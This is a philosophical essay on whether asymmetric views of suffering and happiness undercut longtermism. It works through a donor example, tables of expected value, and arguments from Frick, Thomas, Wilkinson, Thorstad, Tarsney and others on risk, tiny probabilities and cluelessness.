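### Frick and Thomas in defence of the asymmetry

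Frick tries to explain the procreation asymmetry by saying that our reasons to promote wellbeing are conditional. If someone exists, we have reason to make her life go well, but this gives us no reason to ensure that someone exists. Similarly, we have reason to keep the promises we make, but no reason to make extra promises just to keep them. On this view, creating a miserable child is like making a promise and breaking it.

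In *Minimalist views of wellbeing*, Ajantaival treats Frick's view as similar to Fehige's, but with interests in place of preferences, so the aim is to minimise violated interests. On that reading, Frick's view would have the same problem as Fehige's with a long life that contains one frustrated wish, since almost everyone has some interest violated. The asymmetry says that a life worth living is neutral as a whole. Frick can keep this verdict if the standard applies to the whole life and a good life with a few violated interests meets it.

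In later work, Frick answers Broome by letting the ranking of outcomes depend on which ones are available. Everyday cases give this some support. A poor couple who give their child a hard but worthwhile life may do nothing wrong, while a millionaire who gives his child the same life, when he could easily give much more, treats the child badly. Similarly, Frick thinks that when all three of Broome's outcomes are available, the unequal pair is unjust to Beom-seok, who gets 1 when he could have had 4, and this injustice makes the outcome worse than Afryea alone. When the equal pair isn't available, there is no injustice, and the unequal pair is not worse than Afryea alone. Frick can then hold that the equal pair is worse than Afryea alone, as it intuitively seems to be, without contradicting himself.

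Mogensen replies that the three outcomes might arise by chance, without anyone choosing among them, and then nobody treats Beom-seok unjustly. Frick ranks the equal pair below Afryea alone because everyone in the pair is worse off than everyone in the other outcome, which is true whether or not anyone chose. A defender could apply the same rule to any collection of possible outcomes, including those that nobody controls. But then an outcome's value would depend on the collection it belonged to, and it would be hard to assign the future the single number *A* that the longtermist argument requires.

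Teruji Thomas (2019) describes a different kind of asymmetric view, on which good lives can offset bad ones but don't provide a reason to create anyone. This fits what most people think about having children. They believe that a couple who would rather not have a child do nothing wrong, and that having one is permissible because the child is likely to have a good life. Any child might have a miserable life, and if the chance of a good life couldn't offset that risk, it would seem wrong for anyone to become a parent.

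Thomas left open whether a view with this structure is about what we ought to do or about which outcomes are better. If the asymmetry applies only to duties, it doesn't change how good any outcome is. Someone could then accept Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of the future's value, and agree that the world would be better with those 10²⁴ people in it, but deny that anyone has a duty to bring them into existence.

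## Calculating the weight of the far future under each view

An asymmetry between suffering and happiness changes how valuable the future is only if it applies to outcomes, not just to duties. An invented example with round numbers illustrates the size of the change.

Suppose 10¹² people will live in the future if humanity survives. Of these, 99% will have good lives, worth +50 each, and 1% will have bad lives, worth −50 each. A donor can pay for one of three projects.

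- Option A raises the chance of survival by one in a million.
- Option B takes survival as given, and has a one-in-a-million chance of turning half of the bad lives into good ones.
- Option C spares 1,000 people alive now 50 units of suffering each, for certain.

In Sittler's formula, option A raises *P*(*t*), the probability that humanity is still around in each future period, and option B raises *Q*(*t*), the average value of a life in that period.

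On the total view, the good lives add 4.95 × 10¹³ units and the bad ones subtract 5 × 10¹¹, so survival is worth 4.9 × 10¹³. Option A offers a one-in-a-million chance of that, which is worth 4.9 × 10⁷. Option B offers the same chance of improving 5 × 10⁹ lives by 100 units each, which is worth 5 × 10⁵. Option C is worth 1,000 × 50 = 5 × 10⁴. So A is about a hundred times as good as B, and B is ten times as good as C.

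To keep the sums short, the example assumes that the good lives contain only happiness and the bad ones only suffering, except where the table adds something else. It also leaves out the people alive now who would die in an extinction.

### Results for each view

| View | Option A | Option B | Option C | B ÷ C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | +4.9 × 10⁷ | +5 × 10⁵ | +5 × 10⁴ | 10 |
| Fixed ratio, *w* = 3 | +4.8 × 10⁷ | +1 × 10⁶ | +1.5 × 10⁵ | 6.7 |
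| Fixed ratio, *w* = 100 | −5 × 10⁵ | +2.5 × 10⁷ | +5 × 10⁶ | 5 |
| Lexical threshold (lives in agony) | 10,000 more | 5,000 fewer | 1,000 fewer | 5 |
| Suffering-only | −5 × 10⁵ | +2.5 × 10⁵ | +5 × 10⁴ | 5 |
| Tranquilism, moments added up | −2.5 × 10⁶ | +2.4 × 10⁵ | +5 × 10⁴ | 4.8 |
| Antifrustrationism | −5.5 × 10⁶ | +2.3 × 10⁵ | +5 × 10⁴ | 4.5 |
| Procreation asymmetry | no determinate sign | +5 × 10⁵ or +2.5 × 10⁵ | +5 × 10⁴ | 10 or 5 |

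Each view has its own unit of value, so the figures are comparable along a row but not down a column. (This is a problem for anyone who wants to average the views according to how likely each is to be true.)

On the suffering-only view, the 9.9 × 10¹¹ good lives add no value, and survival brings 5 × 10¹¹ units of suffering. Option A is therefore harmful, and its expected harm is ten times the benefit of C.

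In the tranquilism row, each good life has an assumed value of −2 because it still contains ordinary cravings, such as thirst and boredom. A bad life is worth −50, but there are 99 good lives for every bad one, so the good lives account for four-fifths of the total. If every future life were free of craving, option A would be worth zero, the same as an empty future, and no future can be worth more than that under tranquilism.

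The antifrustrationism row assumes that each good life contains frustrated preferences worth −5. This is a slightly larger negative value than the one for cravings, because people can have frustrated preferences without noticing. In both rows, all the present suffering consists of cravings or frustrated preferences, so the value of C doesn't change.

The lexical threshold row assumes that both a life at −50 and the suffering that C prevents lie beyond the threshold. If neither did, the row would match the total view. If only the future suffering did, B would take absolute priority over C, however small B's chance of success.

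### The break-even ratio

With a fixed ratio *w*, the average future life is worth 49.5 − 0.5*w*, and option A is worth a million times that. Both values are negative once *w* exceeds 99. B becomes better than A at a ratio of about 66, and C does at 90. Between 90 and 99, survival is still good, but sparing 1,000 people now is better than a one-in-a-million chance of survival.

The break-even ratio is the total happiness in the future divided by the total suffering. It is 99 here only because 1% of lives are assumed to be bad. It would be 9 if 10% were bad, and 3 if 25% were bad.

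The ratios from the surveys by Caviola and colleagues, roughly 1.5 to 3, barely affect option A in the original example. At *w* = 3, its value falls by only 2% relative to a unit of happiness. But people who considered pushing a button to create a world wanted about 100 happy people for each unhappy one, a ratio just past the break-even point.

The break-even ratio also depends on what the lives contain. If the bad lives were ten times as bad, at −500, it would fall to 9.9. It would fall further, to 5.7, if the bad lives stayed at −50 but each good life consisted of 60 units of happiness and 10 of suffering. Each good life would still be worth +50 on the total view, but most of the suffering in the future would be inside good lives. The "lifetime" version of the view applies the ratio only to lives that are bad overall, so its break-even ratio would still be 99 in this case.

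We also can't safely assume that only 1% of lives are bad. Sittler points out that people killed 65 billion chickens for meat in 2016, most of them from breeds that grow fast enough to cause severe bone and leg disorders. He thinks that if the animals we harm continue to outnumber us several times over, anyone who gives animals significant weight may have to conclude that our survival is bad, even if they hold the total view.

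Kruus argues in *Axiological Cluelessness* that we seem to be significantly or even completely ignorant of whether the long-term future is good on balance. On a strong version of this claim, he finds that reducing existential risk is less cost-effective than some global health charities.

In the example, ignorance has that effect on the total view only if it is almost perfectly balanced. If the average future life is worth either +49 or −49, option A still beats C if the good case has a probability above 50.05%. Ignorance is a bigger problem for someone with a ratio of 10. If the share of bad lives is equally likely to be 1% or 20%, the average life is worth about −8 by her ratio, so option A does harm. On the total view, it would still do a lot of good.

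### Option A on the procreation asymmetry

The future in the example contains more happiness than suffering. On the assumptions used earlier to answer Broome, adding its people is neither better nor worse than adding nobody, so there is no number to multiply by one in a million. The table therefore gives option A no sign. Counting each good life as zero and each bad life in full would give −5 × 10⁵, but Broome's argument ruled out that simple additive view.

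Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, notes that existing theories of the asymmetry give almost no guidance about risk. He proposes three principles. Two of them let us exchange the fortunes of different people, or of one person across different states of the world, as long as each pair of results stays together. Under the third, multiplying the number of people affected makes no difference if the pattern of interests stays the same. Together, the principles imply that a view that settles every choice without risk also settles the risky ones.

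Thomas applies this to a version of the asymmetry on which a choice between two options depends on the welfare of people who exist either way, the welfare of future people up to the number that both options have in common, and the welfare of any extra people in the larger population. The extra people's welfare counts only if it is negative overall. In risky choices, expected numbers and expected welfare replace the actual ones.

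Suppose the donor has to choose between A and C. C makes existing people better off by 5 × 10⁴. A adds a million people in expectation, whose total welfare is positive, so they count for nothing. The donor ought to choose C. If A made nobody worse off and the alternative were to do nothing, she could choose either.

This changes once we include the people alive now. If extinction would kill eight billion of them, option A saves 8,000 in expectation. If each would lose 25 units of welfare by dying, saving them is worth 2 × 10⁵ units, more than option C but less than option B. So on this version of the asymmetry, the case for preventing extinction depends on people who already exist, and the 10¹² future lives add nothing to it.

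Thomas also discusses a stricter version, based on complaints like those Narveson appealed to. On this version, someone with a bad life would have a complaint about being created, and nobody would have one if we created no one, so option A would be wrong. Thomas doesn't find this compelling. Following Joshua Gert, he separates reasons that require us to do something from reasons that only justify it, and he thinks good lives might justify creating some bad ones alongside them.

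### Only the good things lose value

Option B beats option C on every row of the table. It is ten times as good on the total view and about five times as good on the suffering-only view and tranquilism. The ratio is smaller when only suffering counts because B takes the people it helps from −50 to +50, and the gain from 0 to +50 is ignored. If B only brought those lives up to zero, it would be worth 2.5 × 10⁵ on both the total view and the suffering-only view.

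To match C, B needs a one in ten million chance of success on the total view and a one in five million chance on the suffering-only view. Rejecting the value of happiness altogether therefore only doubles the probability that a longtermist needs. Ignoring all probabilities below one in a hundred thousand would eliminate B, but that is a view about risk, which a person could hold with or without an asymmetry.

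The same thing happens in the present. Suppose a fourth option would give 1,000 happy people alive today 50 more units of happiness each. On the suffering-only view this is worth nothing, just like the happiness of someone born in ten thousand years. In the terms of the original formula, asymmetric views change the value of good outcomes and leave the weights for date and probability alone. **Asymmetric views remove or shrink future goods, but they don't discount future suffering.**

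Greaves and MacAskill claim that longtermism would still hold even if preventing extinction did no good, because we could still improve a civilisation that will exist either way. The table supports the structure of their argument, since Option B is an intervention of that kind and does well on every view.

Their numbers are less robust. Their main example is AI that locks a bad regime in place. They estimate that $100 spent on preventing AI catastrophes is worth at least 100 lives, even if only 10¹⁴ people are still to come. That estimate treats a catastrophe as equivalent to losing all those lives, and assumes the lives would have positive value. It doesn't apply on a suffering-only view, where the value of preventing a catastrophe depends entirely on how much suffering the catastrophe would add or prevent.

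The argument also requires that something like option B exists. Sittler sees nothing in his model to suggest that raising the quality of future lives would be less effective than raising the chance of survival, if the improvement lasts long enough. But he mentions that some people think we can have almost no consistent influence on quality so far ahead. If they are right, we could only make survival more or less likely, and we would have to guess whether the future will be good.

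Option B would probably also change who exists, because any large change in history leads people to meet and conceive at different times. Some views that count only effects on particular people can't compare futures with different populations, and Greaves and MacAskill regard such views as implausible for this reason. The complaints-based view can compare them. As Thomas notes, people with bad lives have complaints against the option that creates them, and replacing them with different people who have good lives removes those complaints. On that view B is worth 2.5 × 10⁵, the lower figure in the table, because the new people's happiness doesn't count.

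### Wilkinson's impossibility results

Several critics have suggested that anyone who rejects utilitarianism or the total view can dismiss longtermism without looking at the facts about the future. In *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson (2023) argues that such a critic must reject even what he calls In-Principle Longtermism. This is the claim that in at least one possible choice, a chance of 1 in 1,000 or less of a better long-term future is better than a certain benefit for everyone alive now, even if improving the future changes who will live in it.

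One of his arguments starts with a risk-free case involving one present person and four possible future people, two of whom exist in each outcome.

| Outcome | Present person | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 | Future 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great present, okay future | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Okay present, great future | 0 | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| Rearranged | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | – |

The last two outcomes each have two people at 1 and one at 0, so they are equally good if it doesn't matter who has which life, a principle called anonymity. The rearranged outcome is better than the first because it contains the same people and is better for one of them and worse for nobody. By transitivity, the great future is better than the great present. A critic who disagrees must reject anonymity, transitivity, or the principle that when the same people exist, making someone better off and nobody worse off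 is an improvement.

Many critics would willingly give up anonymity. Wilkinson shows that they would still face a similar problem if they accept only that any two outcomes with the same number of people are comparable. Suppose it is never better to favour the future. He constructs three outcomes that, on this assumption, form a circle in which each is at least as good as the next, so all three must be equally good. But improving one life in one of them makes it better than another, and choosing the improved outcome over that other one favours the future, which contradicts the assumption.

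Neither argument depends on where zero is. If we subtracted 50 from every number in the table, putting the "great" lives at −49 and the "okay" ones at −50, every step would still work. A tranquilist or antifrustrationist can therefore accept the argument, with "great" meaning "less bad". Someone who counts only suffering would reject the principle about making people better off if the improvement consisted of extra happiness. But one example is enough to establish In-Principle Longtermism, and it can be one where the future people suffer less.

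Wilkinson then considers risk. Suppose every future person could have either a great life for certain, or a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fantastic life and otherwise an okay one. If the fantastic life is good enough, the gamble is better for each of them in expectation. If the same people exist either way and the gamble is better for some and worse for none, it seems hard to deny that the gamble is better overall.

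This can happen even on a scale with no positive half. The best possible life on such a scale is worth 0, but there is no limit to how bad a life can be. For example, if an okay life is worth −2,000, a great life −1,999 and a fantastic life 0, the gamble is worth −1,998 to each person, which is better than the −1,999 of a great life.

Preventing extinction is different because it also increases the future population. To extend his results to such actions, Wilkinson generally adds a principle called Benign Excellent Addition. Roughly, if a change makes things better for the existing people, then also adding someone with a sufficiently excellent life doesn't cancel the improvement. Asymmetric views mostly reject this principle in practice, although Wilkinson calls it uncontroversial. For a tranquilist, the new person would have to be completely free of cravings, since otherwise they could outweigh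 the improvement. A supporter of the procreation asymmetry can say that the result isn't worse, but greedy neutrality may stop her from saying that it is at least as good.

His remaining argument about extinction needs no such addition. It relies on the idea that an outcome is better if it has higher total welfare, higher average welfare and less inequality. Adding great lives raises the total only if those lives have positive welfare, which is impossible on a scale with no positive values. His results therefore support B, but not A, under asymmetric views. Wilkinson thinks that rejecting longtermism on purely moral grounds has greater drawbacks than accepting it, and that critics would do better to question its factual claims.

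### Two common mistakes

Someone who thinks happy lives have no positive value can still think that 10¹⁰ miserable lives are a catastrophe, and that preventing half of them would be worth a great deal. The future appears in three places in the sum: the good lives, the bad lives and the difference we could make to them. None of the views in the table puts zero in all three, but doing so is a common mistake. The Global Priorities Institute's summary of the case for longtermism describes people who "care about making lives good but not about making good lives", and it is easy to conclude from this position that future people don't matter until they exist. The donor would then put zero in all three places and choose C.

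Every numerical result in the table also assumes additivity. Tarsney and Thomas describe "arguments from astronomical scale", according to which something matters more because it affects vastly more individuals. These arguments may fail without additivity.

For instance, someone could judge a world by the worst life in it. If history already contains a life at −50, all three options are worth nothing on this view, because A adds no life worse than that, and B and C leave other lives that are just as bad.

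Another view is that we should minimise average suffering. Suppose past animals are so numerous that they determine the average, and that each suffered 5 units. The future in the example contains only 0.5 units of suffering per life, so it lowers the average. Option A therefore does good on this view, though it did harm on the suffering-only view. Tarsney and Thomas found this convergence with a critical-level view, in which the critical level is the average welfare of the background population, meaning everyone our choice doesn't affect. Here that level is −5, so option A is worth (−0.5 + 5) × 10⁶ = +4.5 × 10⁶. Real background populations are certainly large, with trillions of vertebrates alive at any time in the recent past.

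This is hard to accept as the kind of improvement that someone worried about suffering would want. Adding a billion people who each suffered 4 units would also be an improvement. Some participants surveyed by Caviola and colleagues made a similar judgement.

Wilkinson also gives a positive argument for adding up. It combines anonymity with a form of separability, which Mogensen's argument for a threshold also assumed, and the principle that if only one person exists, the outcome is better when she is better off. Together these three principles imply that the value of an outcome is the sum of some measure of each person's welfare. They leave open whether adding a life is ever an improvement, so an asymmetric view can consistently be additive.

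But a person can reject summing benefits across people. Heikkinen, in a reply to Greaves and MacAskill, argues that strong longtermism is incompatible with a range of views that reject it entirely or in some cases. Option B gives any particular future person at most a one-in-a-million chance of gaining 100 units, an expected gain of at most 0.0001. Option C gives each of 1,000 people 50 units for certain. If we compare individuals' expected gains one against one, C is much better. This would be a reason to neglect speculative future suffering, but it applies equally to future happiness, and a person could accept it while giving suffering and happiness equal weight.

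## Small probabilities and poor foresight

Options A and B each have a one-in-a-million chance of achieving anything, while option C is certain to spare 1,000 living people some suffering. Many people would choose C for that reason alone, whatever they thought a happy life was worth. They may believe that nobody should act on such small chances, that some later disaster will probably undo the work, or that we can't tell whether our actions will help or harm the distant future. Negative utilitarians and people who accept the total view can both hold any of these beliefs.

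### Ignoring tiny chances

The simplest rule treats every probability below some cut-off as zero and then calculates expected value as usual. The philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have defended versions of it. A cut-off of one in 100,000 eliminates option A as well as option B. On the suffering-only view, the rule also removes the harm A did, so a donor who follows it has no reason to fund A or to object to it.

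This assumes that the rule applies to the donor's chance of making a difference. It could instead apply to the probability of each outcome. Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of surviving without the donation and a 50.0001% chance with it. Neither probability is near the cut-off, so option A keeps all its value. The rule can even favour the longtermist when applied this way. If a good future is likely and a future of mass torture has a one-in-a-million chance, the sum includes the happiness but not the torture.

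When many people act, it is also unclear whose probability counts. If a million donors each fund a separate project with an independent one-in-a-million chance of success, the chance that at least one project succeeds is about 63%. Each donor who applies the cut-off keeps her money, but a fund that pooled their donations would pay for the projects. It is hard to believe that future suffering matters when one fund pays to prevent it but not when a million individuals do. Petra Kosonen argues that longtermism holds even if small probabilities are discounted, according to a summary of her Global Priorities Institute paper.

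Beckstead and Thomas (2023) illustrate a more basic difficulty with a story in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. A dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance of getting them by only 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, the man's ticket is worth 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and he dies that night.

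Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory of how to value such gambles must have one of three unattractive features. On a reckless theory, the whole series of swaps is worth making, so any certain good is worth giving up for a minute chance of something vast enough. On a timid theory, there is a point at which no increase in the prize could justify a tiny loss of probability. On the remaining theories, betterness is not transitive, so each swap can be an improvement even though the last ticket is no better than the first.

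The cut-off rule is timid. With a cut-off of one in 100,000, the man accepts 11,507 swaps and refuses the next, although it is just like the others. The result is worse when suffering replaces happy years. Someone who follows the rule would accept a trillion years of agony at a probability just below one in 100,000 to avoid a single bad day at a probability just above it.

Beckstead and Thomas think their arguments are especially strong against timidity about bad outcomes. If we rank gambles by expected value, we can avoid recklessness about suffering only if there is a limit to how bad total suffering can be. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that extra years of a bad life become less bad as they accumulate, and the additive views in the donor example have no such limit. On the suffering-only view, no chance of happiness can justify a reckless gamble, but a chance of suffering, however small, can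 outweigh any certain amount of suffering if enough is at stake. Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) defines fanaticism to cover both good and bad outcomes. By that definition, an additive suffering-only view combined with expected value is fanatical only about bad outcomes.

### Lexical thresholds under risk

A lexical threshold view makes small chances matter even more. Suppose the donor can either cure a billion people of migraine for certain or reduce the chance that someone is tortured in the year 3000 by one in 10¹⁵. If torture is beyond the threshold and migraine isn't, and she compares expected amounts of the worst suffering first, she has to choose the second option. This holds for any reduction above zero, however small.

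The same reasoning applies to ordinary life. Driving to a concert very slightly raises the chance that someone burns to death in a crash. The pleasure of the concert can affect the choice only if staying at home carries exactly the same chance of an equally terrible death.

Huemer (2010) argues in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that theories with this structure risk being irrelevant, absurdly demanding or paradoxical. If the priority applied only to harms that are certain to happen, it would hardly ever apply, because hardly anything is certain. If it applied to any chance of harm, however small, it would forbid driving to a concert. An intermediate rule might ignore any chance of torture below 0.1%. Two independent acts that each carry a 0.06% chance would then be acceptable separately but unacceptable together, because their combined chance is about 0.12%.

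One repair is to apply the cut-off to a whole plan or a whole life instead of a single act. This avoids the paradox about pairs, but it makes whether someone may drive tonight depend on how many times she has driven before and will drive again. It also doesn't solve the problem of the million donors.

Another repair is to give up the infinite weight and put a limit on the total badness of milder harms. Suppose all possible headaches together would add up to less than 1,000 units, and one case of torture counts as 10,000. No number of headaches then outweighs certain torture, but enough of them outweigh a 1% chance of it, which counts as only 100. However, once there are enough headaches in the world, a billion more make almost no difference. How bad a headache is would also depend on how many other people have one. This violates the separability principle Mogensen used to derive a threshold,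 so someone persuaded by his argument can't easily adopt this repair.

*Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues that lexical theories can still give satisfactory guidance in risky situations, and Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, proves formal results about which theories with moral constraints can do so. A constraint forbids a kind of act, such as killing an innocent person, and we can usually respect it by doing something else. This seems less likely to help someone who wants to minimise torture from every cause, because some chance of torture remains whatever she does.

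### Other disasters and the expected length of the future

A different reason to discount the far future is that we may not get there. David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* starts with a simple model, which the paper credits to Toby Ord. Each century of human existence has the same value *v*, and each carries the same risk *r* of extinction. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − *r*, the next as well with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on, so the expected value of the future is

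*v*[(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + …] = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

With a risk of 20% per century, the expected value of the future is 4*v*, or four centuries' worth of value. With a risk of 0.1%, it is 999*v*. At ten billion lives per century, the 20% figure gives 4 × 10¹⁰ expected future lives, which is 1/2,500 of Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate.

Now suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*, without affecting later risks. Our chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. If we survive, we gain this century's *v* and the expected value of everything afterwards, which together come to *v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* = *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore

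*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

Even eliminating all of this century's risk is worth only as much as one more century, whether the risk was 20% or 0.1%. The size of the risk cancels out because a high risk means there is more danger to remove, but also that humanity probably won't last long afterwards.

Longtermists can reply that later centuries will be more valuable, because there will be more people with better lives. Thorstad considers two cases, one where value grows in proportion to time and one where it grows with the square of time. The table shows what a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth in each case.

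| Risk per century | Constant value | Linear growth | Quadratic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1*v* | 0.5*v* | 4.5*v* |
| 2% | 0.1*v* | 5*v* | 495*v* |
| 0.2% | 0.1*v* | 50*v* | 49,950*v* |

The large numbers require low risk, but many longtermists believe that risk is high. Thorstad thinks they can best reconcile the two by supposing that we live in a "time of perils", after which risk becomes very low. For example, if the risk is 20% per century for five centuries and one in 10,000 per century from then on, the expected future is worth about 3,280 centuries. He argues that the evidence for such a fall is weak.

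Other risks also affect estimates for particular projects. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, recalculates the benefits of the $250 billion programme against pandemics that Greaves and MacAskill used. On one model of pandemic risk, the original estimate was $18 to $50 per year of life saved. That range barely changes if the risk from all causes is 1% per century, but if the risk is 20%, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. Global health charities can save a year of life for about $100.

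Bostrom's tiny reductions in risk also look larger in these terms. He considered raising the chance of surviving for a billion years by one in 100 million. Thorstad points out that humanity would need a risk below about two in a million in every century to have even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving that long.

All of this holds even if *v* is negative. If each century contains net suffering, a 20% risk leaves an expected four centuries of it. Option B also loses value, because its improvements end when humanity does.

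The exception is a bad future that lasts longer than a good one. Thorstad's models treat every existential catastrophe as extinction, so they leave out a tyranny that is good at preventing its own collapse. Suppose a free civilisation faces a 20% risk of extinction per century and a tyranny faces 0.1%. Even if the tyranny has only a 1% chance of arising, it contributes about ten expected centuries (0.01 × 999), while the free civilisation contributes about four (0.99 × 4). Background risk would then discount happiness much more than suffering because of the tyranny's lower extinction risk, even if suffering and happiness counted equally.

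### Effects that later events cancel

Events other than extinction can also cancel the effects of what we do. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, compares spending $1 million on public health programmes in poor countries, which would produce about 10,000 years of healthy life, with spending it on reducing existential risk over the next thousand years. He assumes that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for that thousand years, it could raise its chance of surviving that period by at least 1%. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

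That difference lasts only until what Tarsney calls a nullifying event. A later catastrophe might destroy civilisation anyway, or, if we had died out, another intelligent species might have replaced us. If such events happen at a rate of λ per year, the chance that our effect survives for *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). This has the same mathematical form as pure time preference, but it describes how long effects last.

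The next table gives the value of reducing existential risk as a multiple of the value of the health programmes. One column assumes that humanity eventually settles other star systems at a tenth of the speed of light, and the other that it stays on Earth.

| Nullifying events per year | Humanity settles space | Humanity stays on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
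| 1 in a million | 47 million | 0.012 |
| 1 in 100 million | 450 billion | 1.2 |

The break-even rate is about 1 in 7,400 if humanity settles space and about 1 in 80 million if it doesn't. Tarsney thinks the actual rate might well be below the first figure, but that requiring it to be below the second is extremely demanding. His other inputs are deliberately pessimistic, though, and he argues that we shouldn't rely on a single best guess for each number. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity settles space, and a one-in-a-thousand chance that the rate is then one in a million or lower, reducing existential risk is at least 47 times as good as the health programmes.

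The longtermist's conclusion therefore holds, but perhaps only because of outcomes with a combined probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. Tarsney is uneasy about this, and anyone who ignores probabilities below some cut-off will reject the result. The same unlikely scenarios dominate on the suffering-only view.

Tarsney's model does have an indirect consequence for asymmetric views. He suggests that reducing existential risk may be better than trying to reform institutions or values, because reforms are easier to undo and someone else might achieve them later anyway. Option B is more like a reform than option A is. A person who sees no value in adding happy lives therefore gives up what may be the most durable way to affect the far future. She has to rely on projects whose effects are more likely to fade, and this may be the best reason for her to give the far future less attention in practice.

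### An expected value that may not exist

So far the calculations have assumed that the future has an expected value. Wilkinson (2022), in *The unexpected value of the future*, argues that it may not have one. He starts with a gamble from decision theory called the Pasadena game, which pays 2 with probability 1/2, −2 with probability 1/4, 8/3 with probability 1/8, and so on, with ever larger gains and losses. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives

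1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

We can make this series add up to any total by changing the order of its terms. Since the terms have no natural order in the game, it has no expected value.

Wilkinson's more realistic example is a civilisation that spreads into isolated clusters, each of which may found new clusters or die out. As the clusters multiply, it becomes less and less likely that they will all die out. Their inhabitants may on average have good lives or bad ones. The probability density for a future of total value *v*, when *v* is large, is then roughly

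*p*(*v*) = *a* / |*v*|^(3/2),

where *a* is a constant. On this formula, a future more than 100 times as large as some given size is only ten times less likely than one above that size. The stakes grow faster than the chances shrink. The good futures add up to plus infinity and the bad ones to minus infinity, so there is no meaningful total. If we give this model any chance at all of being right, expected value theory cannot rank any of our options, including whether to save a child today.

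If only suffering counts, the good futures no longer contribute, so the expected value is minus infinity instead of undefined. Expected value still can't rank the options, because an option that halved all future suffering would also have an expected value of minus infinity. But a person who counts only suffering can still call one option better than another if, for every possible amount of suffering, it gives a lower chance of exceeding that amount. By that test, option B is better than doing nothing and option A is worse. On the total view, the test can't rank option A against doing nothing, since survival makes both enormous happiness and enormous misery more likely.

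One of Wilkinson's solutions is to let extra value count for less and less as outcomes become more extreme in either direction. For instance, if we replace each value with its fourth root, keeping the sign, a future with 10,000 times as much suffering counts as only ten times as bad. This does discount astronomical suffering, but it discounts happiness as well, and Wilkinson thinks our attitude to risk should not depend on which gambles we face.

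He prefers to trim the same small probability from each end of the range of outcomes, calculate the expected value of the rest, and then let the trimmed probability shrink to zero. He says this supports an even stronger form of longtermism. With the density above, the result grows without limit if good futures are slightly more likely than equally large bad ones. Someone who counts bad futures four times as heavily would need good futures to be more than twice as likely for the same result, because the chance of exceeding a given size is inversely proportional to the square root of that size.

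### Not knowing whether we help or harm

Wilkinson also describes someone choosing between Sugar Puffs and Frosties for breakfast. Either could change the distant future in countless ways, but she has no evidence that one is more likely than the other to change it for the better, so it seems reasonable to let these possibilities cancel out. Choices like option B are harder because there is evidence on both sides. A campaign for better institutions might protect people for centuries, or it might strengthen a state that later abuses its power, and nobody has a principled way to weigh these possibilities.

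Suppose the donor thinks B is just as likely to affect the future as before, but could make it worse by as much as she had hoped to improve it. Her evidence fits any probability between 40% and 60% that an effect would be an improvement. On the total view, the expected value of B is then anywhere between −10⁵ and +10⁵. Option C is worth 5 × 10⁴, which is inside that range, so she can't say that either option is better.

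In a series of essays on unawareness published in 2025, Anthony DiGiovanni argues that many important consequences of our actions have never occurred to us, so we can't even give them probabilities. If an impartial altruist has to take them into account, she may have no reason to choose any option over another. This affects C too, because the people it helps will have children and change other people's lives, with effects that last as long as B's.

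One could reply that a rational person should settle on a precise probability even when the evidence is thin. Tarsney assumes this in his paper. DiGiovanni answers that such a number would be arbitrary, and the example gives him some support. If the donor's best guess is 51%, B is worth +10⁴ and C is better, but at 56% B would be worth +6 × 10⁴ and would be better than C. It is hard to imagine what evidence the donor could use to choose between these figures.

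Jesse Clifton, DiGiovanni and co-authors proposed another response in 2025, which they call bracketing. The donor sets aside the consequences she is clueless about and decides based on the rest. She knows that C will spare 1,000 people some suffering and has no idea what either option will do to people in the year 3000, so she chooses C. Most people already do something close to this.

The difficulty with bracketing is deciding how to group the people affected. If the donor considers each person separately, the 1,000 people clearly benefit, and she can set aside everyone else. If she considers everyone C will affect as one group, she is clueless about the group and has to set aside the 1,000 as well. Considering people separately seems natural, but it needs a defence, especially from someone who thinks it doesn't matter who suffers. Bracketing may also seem to ignore future people merely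 because effects on them are hard to predict. Its supporters can reply that they would count any such effects they could foresee.

The donor knows as little about whether her campaign will prevent suffering in the year 3000 as about whether it will create happiness. So if bracketing is right, negative and classical utilitarians have the same reason to set aside the campaign's effects in the year 3000.

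### Risk aversion and the worst futures

Attitudes to risk can also bias someone who values happiness and suffering equally towards avoiding suffering. Pettigrew's *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022) describes a donor who accepts the total view and has to choose between a fund that prevents extinction and one that brings about a peaceful end to humanity. Pettigrew considers four possible futures, with these values and probabilities.

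| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | +10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Middling | +10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | +10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

Each fund can change the probability of extinction by one in 100,000. The long happy future is a hundred times as likely as the long miserable one, so preventing extinction has by far the higher expected value, equivalent to about a billion years of extremely happy life.

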